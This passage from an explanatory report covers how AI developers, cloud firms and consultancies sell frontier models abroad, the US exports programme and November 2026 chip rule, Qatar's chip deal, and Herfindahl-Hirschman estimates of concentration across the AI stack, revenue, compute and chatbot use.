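IT consultancies are a second set of middlemen. Anthropic announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 of its staff in 56 countries and build products on it for banks, hospitals and public bodies. Cognizant is rolling Claude out to 350,000 employees. In Korea, LG's IT arm will deploy it across the LG group, and Samsung's IT arm is deploying it at Samsung Electronics. A public body that hires one of these firms may come to rely on Claude without ever dealing with Anthropic.

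### Google and Microsoft

Google is building its largest AI site outside the United States at Visakhapatnam, a port in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. It promised in October 2025 to spend $15 billion there over five years and broke ground in April 2026. The site will run Gemini and Google Search, according to Khaleej Times' *Google breaks ground on $15 billion Indian AI megahub* (2026). Its planned capacity is about 1 gigawatt, compared with about 1.3 gigawatts for all of India's data centres today. Jacob's *Google begins work on $15 bn AI hub in Vizag* reports that two Indian companies, AdaniConneX and Airtel's Nxtra, will construct the buildings on 601 acres allotted by the state, and that three submarine cables will come ashore nearby.

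The state's chief minister expects to open the site in September 2028. It is still being built, and some residents oppose it because they fear its effect on the environment, according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026). On December 1, 2026, Google and the state government added plans to assemble AI hardware locally and to support small businesses, schools and health care, as The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026) reported. Google can fill the site with its own search and Gemini traffic, so the project is less vulnerable than OpenAI's in Norway, where the developer had to find another tenant when OpenAI did not sign.

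Microsoft already has more of its foreign capacity running. It operates over 80 cloud regions (groups of data centres that each serve one area) in 34 countries. In August 2026 it announced its largest Indian deployment, in Hyderabad, with HDFC Bank and the Adani Group among the first customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains After Microsoft Opens Its Biggest India Data Center Yet*. Amazon, which also has a region in Hyderabad, has pledged $12.7 billion to India in two instalments.

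Microsoft also says it is on pace to spend $50 billion in the Global South by 2030, including $17.5 billion in India. Its president, Brad Smith, justified the spending with the company's own survey of AI use. In the second half of 2025, 25% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 14% in the Global South, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft on track to invest $50 billion by end of decade* (2026). His argument resembles OpenAI's argument about a "capability overhang", and Microsoft too would profit from closing the gap. In September 2026, the company announced plans to spend at least $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030, according to Warner's *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (2026).

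Most governments and large firms already use these companies' software, an advantage that data centres don't provide. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant inside Word, Excel and Teams, and Google has put Gemini into Gmail, Search and Android phones. Officials can start using AI by renewing a licence, without a high-profile deal. Microsoft can also change which models Copilot uses, so a ministry that bought it can end up using models from a developer it didn't choose. Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models until September 2025, when Microsoft agreed to add Anthropic's.

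### Meta, xAI and Mistral

Meta needs even less from governments, because billions of people use WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. In May 2025 it announced that its assistant had reached a billion monthly users across those apps. Many of them probably found it as a new button in WhatsApp rather than seeking out a chatbot, so the figure is weak evidence of how much they rely on it. Meta doesn't charge them and earns its money from advertising.

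Elon Musk's xAI has sought electricity and capital in the Gulf. In November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, along with a plan to offer Grok across the country. The next month it agreed with El Salvador to bring Grok to more than a million pupils, far more than OpenAI's school project in Estonia serves. Both announcements described plans, and the pupil figure is a target.

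Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, offers Europeans a supplier under European law. It publishes the weights of some models and lets customers run others on their own machines, which appeals to banks and armed forces. It still relies on investors and suppliers from outside Europe. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025 by investing €1.3 billion, but American venture funds and Nvidia also own shares. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that also backs Mistral's American rivals, is a partner in its planned campus near Paris. Mistral's data centres run on Nvidia chips, so a European government that buys from it avoids an American developer's control over the model but still depends on the American chip supply.

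### Chinese developers and open weights

DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025, under a licence that allows commercial use without a fee. Companies abroad could run the model on their own chips or pay a local cloud provider to run it, so DeepSeek did not have to open offices, sign customers or build data centres there. But it earned nothing from those copies and could not see what people did with them.

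Developers that give away their models' weights still make money by charging for access to the models on their own servers. For a small customer, this is often cheaper than buying the chips to run a large model. Alibaba has a cloud business with data centres abroad, and its free Qwen models may bring it customers. In July 2025, Moonshot AI added a condition to its licence for Kimi K2 that requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The condition gives Moonshot publicity from its most successful users but does not require them to pay a royalty.

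Zhipu, a Beijing developer, comes closer to OpenAI's method. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that Zhipu was offering models to governments in South-East Asia, the Gulf and Africa to run on their own infrastructure. OpenAI competes with Zhipu, and its warning described offers rather than sales.

Chinese models have spread furthest where American ones are blocked or expensive. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek was popular in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and was gaining users across Africa. Richer countries use Chinese models too. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on Qwen.

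American developers also sell to Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google have sold advanced AI to the Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although the parent companies are on a Pentagon list, Constantin reported. US export controls do not restrict Singapore. Anthropic refuses to sell to such customers and has urged the US government to widen the controls, which would require its competitors to refuse them too.

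### What the developer still controls after the sale

Foreign customers can lose access to a closed model quickly, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. On June 12, the company received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models running, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. When Anthropic opened its Seoul office five days later, its two best models were still unavailable to Korean customers.

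Buying the models through a cloud company did not protect customers from losing access. Amazon confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. Even a customer whose data never left Korea would have lost the models. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Some American organisations had been allowed to use Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

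Updates give the developer a less visible form of control. Many companies connect their software to a general model name, and the developer decides which version that name refers to, so it can change how a customer's product behaves even without a shutdown. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check those names and their fallback settings after the shutdown, since some might have been using a restricted model without knowing it.

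Developers can also revise their rules on data. Anthropic mentioned a new policy of keeping customer data for 30 days in its statement about the shutdown, reprinted in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026). A large buyer can negotiate storage terms, but a school or small firm usually has to accept the standard ones. Buyers face similar problems with price. Customers who pay by use face larger bills as they come to depend on a model, and Rwanda will have to find out what its teachers' licences cost after the three years end.

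| Route | Off switch | Price | Data | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from the developer (ChatGPT, Claude) | Developer | Developer sets it, within any contract | Developer processes it and sets the standard terms | Developer replaces and retires models |
| Through a cloud company (Claude on Amazon) | Developer or cloud company | Cloud company bills and keeps a fee | Can stay in a chosen region | Developer makes them; cloud company offers them |
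| Inside existing software or apps (Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI) | Software company | Part of a licence, or free with advertising | Software company holds it | Software company, which may also change the developer |
| Open weights on a hired cloud (DeepSeek, Qwen) | Cloud company; the customer can move | Cloud companies compete on it | Cloud company processes it | Customer can keep the old version |
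| Open weights on the customer's own machines | Customer | Usually no licence fee; chips, power and staff | Customer | Customer |

The option in the last row gives a government the most control but also requires the most from it. The government must supply chips, electricity and engineers who can keep the system secure, and it gets no automatic improvements. It also depends on the developer continuing to release its weights. DeepSeek cannot withdraw R1, but it could withhold the weights of a later model. A ministry that had built its services on free Chinese weights would then have to pay, find another supplier or keep using an increasingly outdated model.

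## What part does the US government play in the expansion?

The US government, through the Commerce Department, promotes American AI products abroad and decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced AI chips. On November 16, 2026, the department named the first groups of companies whose products American diplomats will offer to foreign governments, and also released a rule tightening chip exports. For a government that wants a large data centre, the chip licence usually matters more than the diplomats' help, because American companies are eager to sell without an introduction but can't ship restricted chips without permission.

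### The exports programme

Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, directed the Commerce Department to promote the whole AI stack abroad as a package. The department began in October 2025 by asking companies what they needed from the programme, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Department of Commerce Announces American AI Exports Program Implementation* (2025). On April 1, 2026, it invited consortia of companies to apply. Each consortium had to offer hardware, systems for preparing data, AI models, security and finished applications. The State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office would help Commerce judge the proposals, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026).

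Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed on June 30, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia. Several companies lead more than one, so the published list has 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Salesforce, which makes business software, leads another consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's package combines its own cloud and models with models from other developers.

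By then the American AI Exports Program had become the American SI Exports Program. A footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the administration now uses in place of "artificial intelligence" under another executive order. The new name does not mean that the packages contain more advanced technology.

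Each chosen package goes on what officials call a menu, which American commercial diplomats show to foreign buyers. The consortium also gets government advocacy, priority in the queue for export licences and referrals to federal lenders, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*. It is not given a contract, and Commerce can still refuse it a licence and lenders can still refuse it financing. Priority in the queue may be the most useful benefit, because Commerce has reportedly had large licensing backlogs and lost many staff, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026).

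OpenAI calls itself an "anchor partner" of the programme. Commerce's term for a lead company is "anchor member", so OpenAI appears to lead at least one consortium. On November 17, the day after Commerce named the consortia, OpenAI signed a memorandum with Chile and announced that the programme supported it.

Whether Anthropic leads a consortium is less clear. Days before the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than two dozen companies would become "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. Commerce named 19 lead companies, so the Journal's sources were either counting ordinary members too or expecting a longer list. Even if Anthropic doesn't lead a consortium, Claude could reach foreign buyers in another company's package, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft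 all resell it.

### From the diffusion rule to the November rule

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the controls worldwide. The rule placed 18 countries in its most favoured tier and limited how many chips many others could receive. It also controlled exports of the weights of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance control of the technology, promotion of American products and leverage in deals with other countries.

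Companies and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally withdrew it. Its replacement is narrower and focuses on Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries and smugglers who divert chips to China through third countries.

Export controls already required suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, but the company could often rent the same kind of chips from a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. Under the new rule, an exporter also needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that rents a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers computing rented to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

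The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) took from TechCrunch. That is less than 1% of the chips that OpenAI and its partners originally planned for Narvik. Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them would reach the limit.

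The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so a data centre owner can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several sites. The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it then needs permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters have to ask the data centre who owns and controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the government will presume that the exporter knew about the Chinese use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

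Data centres that already rent this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so a Chinese shopping site can still rent chips abroad to choose what its customers see. Officials will judge other applications case by case.

Some of the rule's claims about earlier law may end up in court. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that licenses exports, maintains that suppliers already needed a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, and it urges those that supplied without one to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's account of the older law "contestable".

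### South-East Asia, Brazil and the UAE

Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor buying the same chips has to apply for one. The rule does not stop people in these countries from using American models, so OpenAI's bank customers in Brazil can keep using its models.

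The US had been easing its controls on chip exports to the UAE. Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* reported that in July 2026 the bureau placed the country in Country Group A:5, a set of trusted partners, and approved its government and selected companies to receive AI chips without individual licences. The bureau's summary of the November rule does not list the UAE among the newly restricted countries. But Holland & Knight found that the rule requires a licence for chips going there unless everyone in the transaction has prior approval. OpenAI already has that approval, so its project should be able to continue, but an Emirati company without it would have to apply for a licence.

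| Where the chips are going | What the exporter needs from November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | A licence |
| A company headquartered in one of those countries, wherever it operates | A licence |
| Other countries already under control, including most of the Middle East | A licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | A licence, except for US-headquartered companies if the exporter files reports |
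| UAE | A licence, unless everyone involved has prior approval |
| Most remaining countries | No licence, if the data centre stays below the limit for Chinese customers |

The Commerce Department can add countries to the list. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower trade status, which gives Malaysia, for example, a reason to police its own data centres.

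The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts the chips, and critics had accused its secretary, Howard Lutnick, of failing to close loopholes that could give Chinese companies access to them. The bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and helped write the November rule, which suggests that the White House did not let Commerce balance promotion and restriction on its own.

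### Qatar's 300,000 chips

On November 23, a week after releasing the rule, Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. QAI, Qatar's national AI company, may receive up to 100,000 of them, and up to 200,000 may go to data centres that American companies operate in Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The agreement sets requirements for physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and the bureau will monitor compliance.

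These numbers are ceilings, so actual purchases may be lower. If Qatar uses the full allowance, American companies will run the data centres that hold two-thirds of the chips. The buildings will be in Qatar, and Qatari customers may get faster or cheaper service, but Qatar's national company will operate only a third of the computing power.

The diffusion rule would have set chip limits for many countries in advance. Qatar instead negotiated its limit directly with Washington, and negotiating makes it easier for the United States to ask for something in return. The Commerce Department presented the agreement as a successor to a 2025 economic partnership that it values at $1.2 trillion or more, including Qatari investment in the United States. The UAE's chip agreement commits it to match its spending on AI infrastructure at home with investment in American infrastructure. A rich country can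 get more chips this way than a fixed quota would have allowed. Poorer countries have less to offer, and under a published rule they would at least have known what to expect.

The US government could now both promote and license the same sale. Suppose an American consortium offers Qatar a system for its hospitals. A diplomat can introduce the consortium to the health ministry, the Qatar agreement already allows for the chips, and the consortium's designation moves its licence application up the queue. The same officials could also delay the application if they wanted something from the consortium or Qatar.

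### What the government can ask of the companies

The US government can quickly turn against an AI company, as it did with Anthropic. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon. A judge in California ruled for the company, but in April an appeals panel in Washington refused to block the designation in a separate, narrower case. Until the courts settle both cases, it will be unclear whether the government can use this power to punish a supplier for limiting how its product is used.

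A contributor to the law and policy site Just Security called the breadth of the June order against Anthropic's two newest models "unprecedented". Yet by November officials were reportedly preparing to name Anthropic a national champion. The administration may see no contradiction in promoting a company abroad while fighting it at home. But each new benefit gives the government something else it could take away from the company.

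Courts offer developers less protection in export disputes than they did over the Pentagon's designation, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review. So a developer that sells abroad has a strong reason to avoid quarrels with the administration, even when it thinks it is right. If it quietly made a concession to protect a licence, no one outside the company would learn of it.

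President Trump has also talked about the government taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The government took a similar stake in August 2025, when it acquired about 10% of Intel, the American chipmaker. Shares in the AI developers would give taxpayers part of any profits, and supporters can argue that the public deserves a return if the state helps these companies sell. But the government would also be deciding on export licences for companies it partly owned and for their competitors, so it could favour its own investments without using its votes as a shareholder.

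### Would customers otherwise buy Chinese systems?

Executive Order 14320 aims to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", chiefly China. Huawei and other Chinese companies have been expanding in Europe and Latin America, and supporters of the programme worry that early sales will be hard to undo. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that once a country runs its hospitals or power grid on one supplier's AI, changing supplier becomes nearly impossible, and that American products bring American standards for privacy and security with them.

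The UAE is good evidence for this argument, because it agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. Chile is weaker evidence, because its memorandum with OpenAI leaves it free to choose Chinese models later. Many users of DeepSeek or Qwen chose them because the weights are free, and the US government's offer of complete American packages does little for developers abroad who want one cheap model.

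In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published by Just Security in June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) accept the aim of the programme but argue that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

Chile's agreement fits their criticism. OpenAI and the Chilean ministry signed it one day after Commerce named the consortia, so they must have done most of the work before OpenAI had the designation. Officials may have helped earlier, but the designation itself is very unlikely to have produced the agreement. In the Gulf, by contrast, companies wanted to build and governments wanted to pay, but neither could go ahead without chip licences. Washington's permission clearly changed the outcome there, though this is stronger evidence for the value of licences than for the value of promotion.

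The think tank CNAS (2025) had recommended concentrating on "swing markets", countries that matter strategically but where private companies may invest too little. Leicht argued in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that promoted exports have to reach places the market does not already serve. Commerce's selection rules partly reflect this idea. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, each applicant had to name a target market and the foreign competition there, and it had a stronger case if American involvement could sway the buyer's choice. Whether the rules worked will depend on where the 33 consortia make sales. New contracts in countries that had been leaning towards Huawei would be a much greater success than another data centre in the Gulf.

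The government's conduct could also drive buyers away. The foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June had done nothing wrong, and no export package can guarantee that they won't lose access again. An article in Just Security argued that the American shift away from a rules-based export system is leading India to hedge against relying too heavily on American technology.

### More sellers, but perhaps the same suppliers

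The exports programme is open to many companies besides the frontier developers. Consortia can have any number of members, and foreign companies can join if they are not Chinese. A German cybersecurity company or a Japanese maker of data-centre equipment could sell through a consortium. On November 30 the Commerce Department opened a second route, for groups that form around a particular deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the buyer wants, so a small company no longer has to find partners for a complete package. CNAS had recommended this kind of flexibility a year earlier.

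The choice of chips and models may be narrower than the count of 33 consortia suggests. A company can belong to several consortia, so many of the packages could contain the same Nvidia chips and models from the same few developers. The rules favour hardware with at least 51% American content. The company that supplies the model must be at least 51% American-owned, although it may adapt an open-weight model instead of building its own. Chinese models are excluded, which rules out most of the best-known open-weight alternatives. The programme probably widens the market for security and application companies but does little to reduce the dominance of the leading chip and model suppliers.

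The chip rule favours large American companies more directly. In the five newly restricted countries, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can expand without the licences that local data-centre owners need. The paperwork also favours companies with experienced legal departments. Even OpenAI has relied on its cloud supplier Oracle to deal with export controls abroad, and OpenAI's infrastructure chief called Oracle "our one-stop-shop for any country", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Oracle Helping Handle Chip Export Controls* (2025). A smaller developer expanding overseas will probably have to rent from the same few cloud companies, even where a local data centre is cheaper.

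## How concentrated is frontier AI when it is measured?

The AI industry's score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) depends heavily on whether economists count money, users, requests, chips or models. By one count from summer 2026, the industry is as concentrated as a market of almost nine equal firms. By another, it is as concentrated as a market of one and a half.

### How the index works

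Written as a formula, with s for each firm's percentage share, the index is:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The squares of those shares are 900, 900, 400 and 400, which add up to a score of 2,600. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 60% of a market adds 3,600 points, while six firms with 10% each add 600 in total.

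Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In the Justice Department's example, that number is about 3.8, slightly below four because the four firms differ in size.

American antitrust agencies consider a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), and highly concentrated above 1,800. They lowered the upper threshold from 2,500 in their 2023 guidelines, which Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treats as current. A score of 1,800 corresponds to about 5.6 equal-sized firms, so a market of five such firms would exceed the threshold and a market of six would not. The agencies use the threshold to screen mergers. A market above it may still be competitive, since a firm can also win a large share by having a better product.

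### From models to gallium

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI stack. The last column here divides 10,000 by each score.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19%, one developer | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | 63%, three firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74%, three firms | 2,030 | 4.9 |
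| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, one firm | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 | 1.0 (countries) |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into one part. ASML's lithography machines print the finest circuits on the chips. Producers recover gallium, a metal used in chips, while refining aluminium ore.

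These scores are minimums, because Akimitsu squared only the shares of firms named individually in the data. The packaging score is TSMC's 90% share squared. Akimitsu gives no score for AI processors but reports that one firm sells about 86% of them, so the same method gives a minimum of 7,396.

A high score does not necessarily mean that customers pay high prices. Gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in its price would barely make the chip more expensive. But a manufacturer cannot make the chip without it. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

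Akimitsu also scored the model layer by the developer's home country, counting the frontier models released each year. The index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, which is equivalent to 1.8 countries with equal shares. The 2026 score covers only 23 models released by July, so a few more releases could change it a lot. In 2025, a full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones released 68. Those two shares alone give a score of about 4,040, or 2.5 equal countries. The 2025 releases score only about 490 when grouped by developer instead of country. But counting releases gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users.

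### Why OpenRouter is a weak stand-in for the market

Akimitsu argues that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the wrong part of the stack, because the model layer is its "least concentrated and most contestable part". The evidence that the chip layers are concentrated is strong, since nobody disputes that ASML is the only maker of its kind of machine. The evidence that the model layer is less concentrated is weaker. It consists of a count of releases, which doesn't measure how much people use each model, and usage figures from a single website.

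OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to many developers' models through one account. It attracts people who want to compare models or switch between them, so its users probably spread their requests more widely than most customers do. Its data don't include what people type into ChatGPT, a bank's direct contract with Anthropic or a ministry's Copilot licences. Its rankings measure how much text models process, so a request to a cheap model counts as much as an equally long request to an expensive one.

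OpenRouter's results also look very different from those elsewhere. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter and American developers' models about 33%, but China's DeepSeek had only 4% of the sessions on leading chatbots that summer. Akimitsu calls the OpenRouter figure a proxy and warns that it is a snapshot of one platform, but still concludes that the model market is competitive. The data support a narrower conclusion, that programmers who can switch models easily use many different ones.

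### The same index applied to revenue

Revenue is a better guide to who is winning customers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to a Financial Express report on its amended share prospectus. OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to Jin's description of documents for its investors. OpenAI is not a listed company, so its figure can't be checked against a public filing.

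The other developers' sales are the unknown part. Call their combined total R, in billions of dollars, and suppose first that so many small firms share it that their squares add almost nothing. Then:

HHI ≈ 10,000 × (17² + 10²) ÷ (27 + R)²

The score falls to 1,800 if R is about $19.5 billion, which brings 27 + R to about 46.5. The score is higher if a single firm makes all the remaining sales.

| Other developers' combined sales in the quarter | HHI if many small firms share them | HHI if one firm makes them all |
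|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 3,800 | 4,040 |
| $10 billion | 2,840 | 3,570 |
| $19.5 billion | 1,800 | 3,560 |
| $30 billion | 1,200 | 3,970 |

The other developers would therefore need to have sold more than Anthropic together, with no large firm among them, which seems unlikely. Google is the most likely large third seller, but it counts Gemini's business customers in its cloud division, so there is no separate figure. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, describes the American business market as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is only now joining. A reasonable guess is that everyone else sold $5 billion to $10 billion in total, which would put the index between 2,840 and 4,040.

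OpenAI and Anthropic count cloud sales differently, but this makes little difference to the result. OpenAI includes its share of some of these sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If Anthropic's method raised OpenAI's quarterly revenue by 30%, to $13 billion, the other developers would need about $20.4 billion in sales to bring the index down to 1,800. OpenAI's total also includes advertising in ChatGPT, which recently reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 6% of the company's total, too little to change the result.

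### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds with that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

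The market probably scores below 1,800, the threshold for high concentration, even though five firms hold 71% of it. Epoch puts Google's share at around a quarter and Meta's at roughly a tenth, which leaves about 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If those three held equal shares, the five firms would contribute about 1,160 points. If one of the three held as much as Google and another held the rest, the five would contribute about 1,470. The remaining 29% belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese companies and others, so it should add little.

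The ownership data have gaps. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and sometimes credits a data centre to one company when several own it. It also assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear as owners.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at that time, which Epoch converted into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI used 11% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and OpenAI used 14%.

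OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used roughly 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta own about a third, but Google rents much of its share to cloud customers, and both companies also use chips to choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see. Epoch's first guess is that their AI laboratories got about half of that third, or some 15% of the world total. The five best-resourced developers together therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. It also leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's figure by about a quarter.

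### From 20% to 80% in five years

Epoch also worked out how quickly this could change. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year, while the world's supply triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The formula gives the two firms a combined share of 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch rounds to about 80%. If they split 80% equally, they alone would add 3,200 points to the index. The formula passes 100% a few months into the sixth year, which is impossible, so before then the two firms' growth would have to slow or the world's supply would have to grow faster.

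The starting figure is 20%, the top of Epoch's 15% to 20% range for the two firms. Starting from 15%, their share would reach 63% after five years. The growth rates come from a short record, in which OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 and the world's supply tripled in 2025. Epoch calls the calculation "naïve" and says there is too little data to draw a stable trend.

The two firms would also have to pay for all this. The industry's spending on chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the two firms had taken most of the existing supply, they could keep quadrupling only if that spending more than doubled every year. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

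Epoch published the calculation in May, just after Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. Growth has since slowed. In October, businesses' spending on usage rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, according to Kharazian, and OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat over October and November. This makes five years of quadrupling look less likely than it did in May. The two firms can still gain share by renting existing chips from weaker competitors. Anthropic has agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

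### Chatbot users

All the available counts of chatbot use put the concentration index well above 1,800, but the exact figure varies. In October 2026, ChatGPT had 56.6% of visits to the websites of seven leading chatbots, Gemini had 24.7% and Claude had 11.7%, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). The seven shares give an index of about 3,970. A year earlier, ChatGPT's share was 71.8%, according to El Destape's *¿ChatGPT o Gemini?*, and the index was at least 5,340.

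But most people open a chatbot in an app on their phone. The marketing agency Graphite added app sessions to website visits and found that ChatGPT had 81.4% of the combined total from July to September. Claude had 6.8%, Gemini 5% and DeepSeek 4%, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). These shares give a concentration index of about 6,720, equivalent to a market of 1.5 equal-sized firms. Only 8.8% of the sessions were in the United States.

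Both sets of shares come from the data company Similarweb, so they differ almost entirely because of app use. ChatGPT had 61.35 billion sessions in September but only 5.9 billion website visits, which means website figures cover less than a tenth of its use. Graphite's count is incomplete too, since it leaves out desktop apps for lack of reliable data, and both firms have a commercial interest in the subject, as Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* points out.

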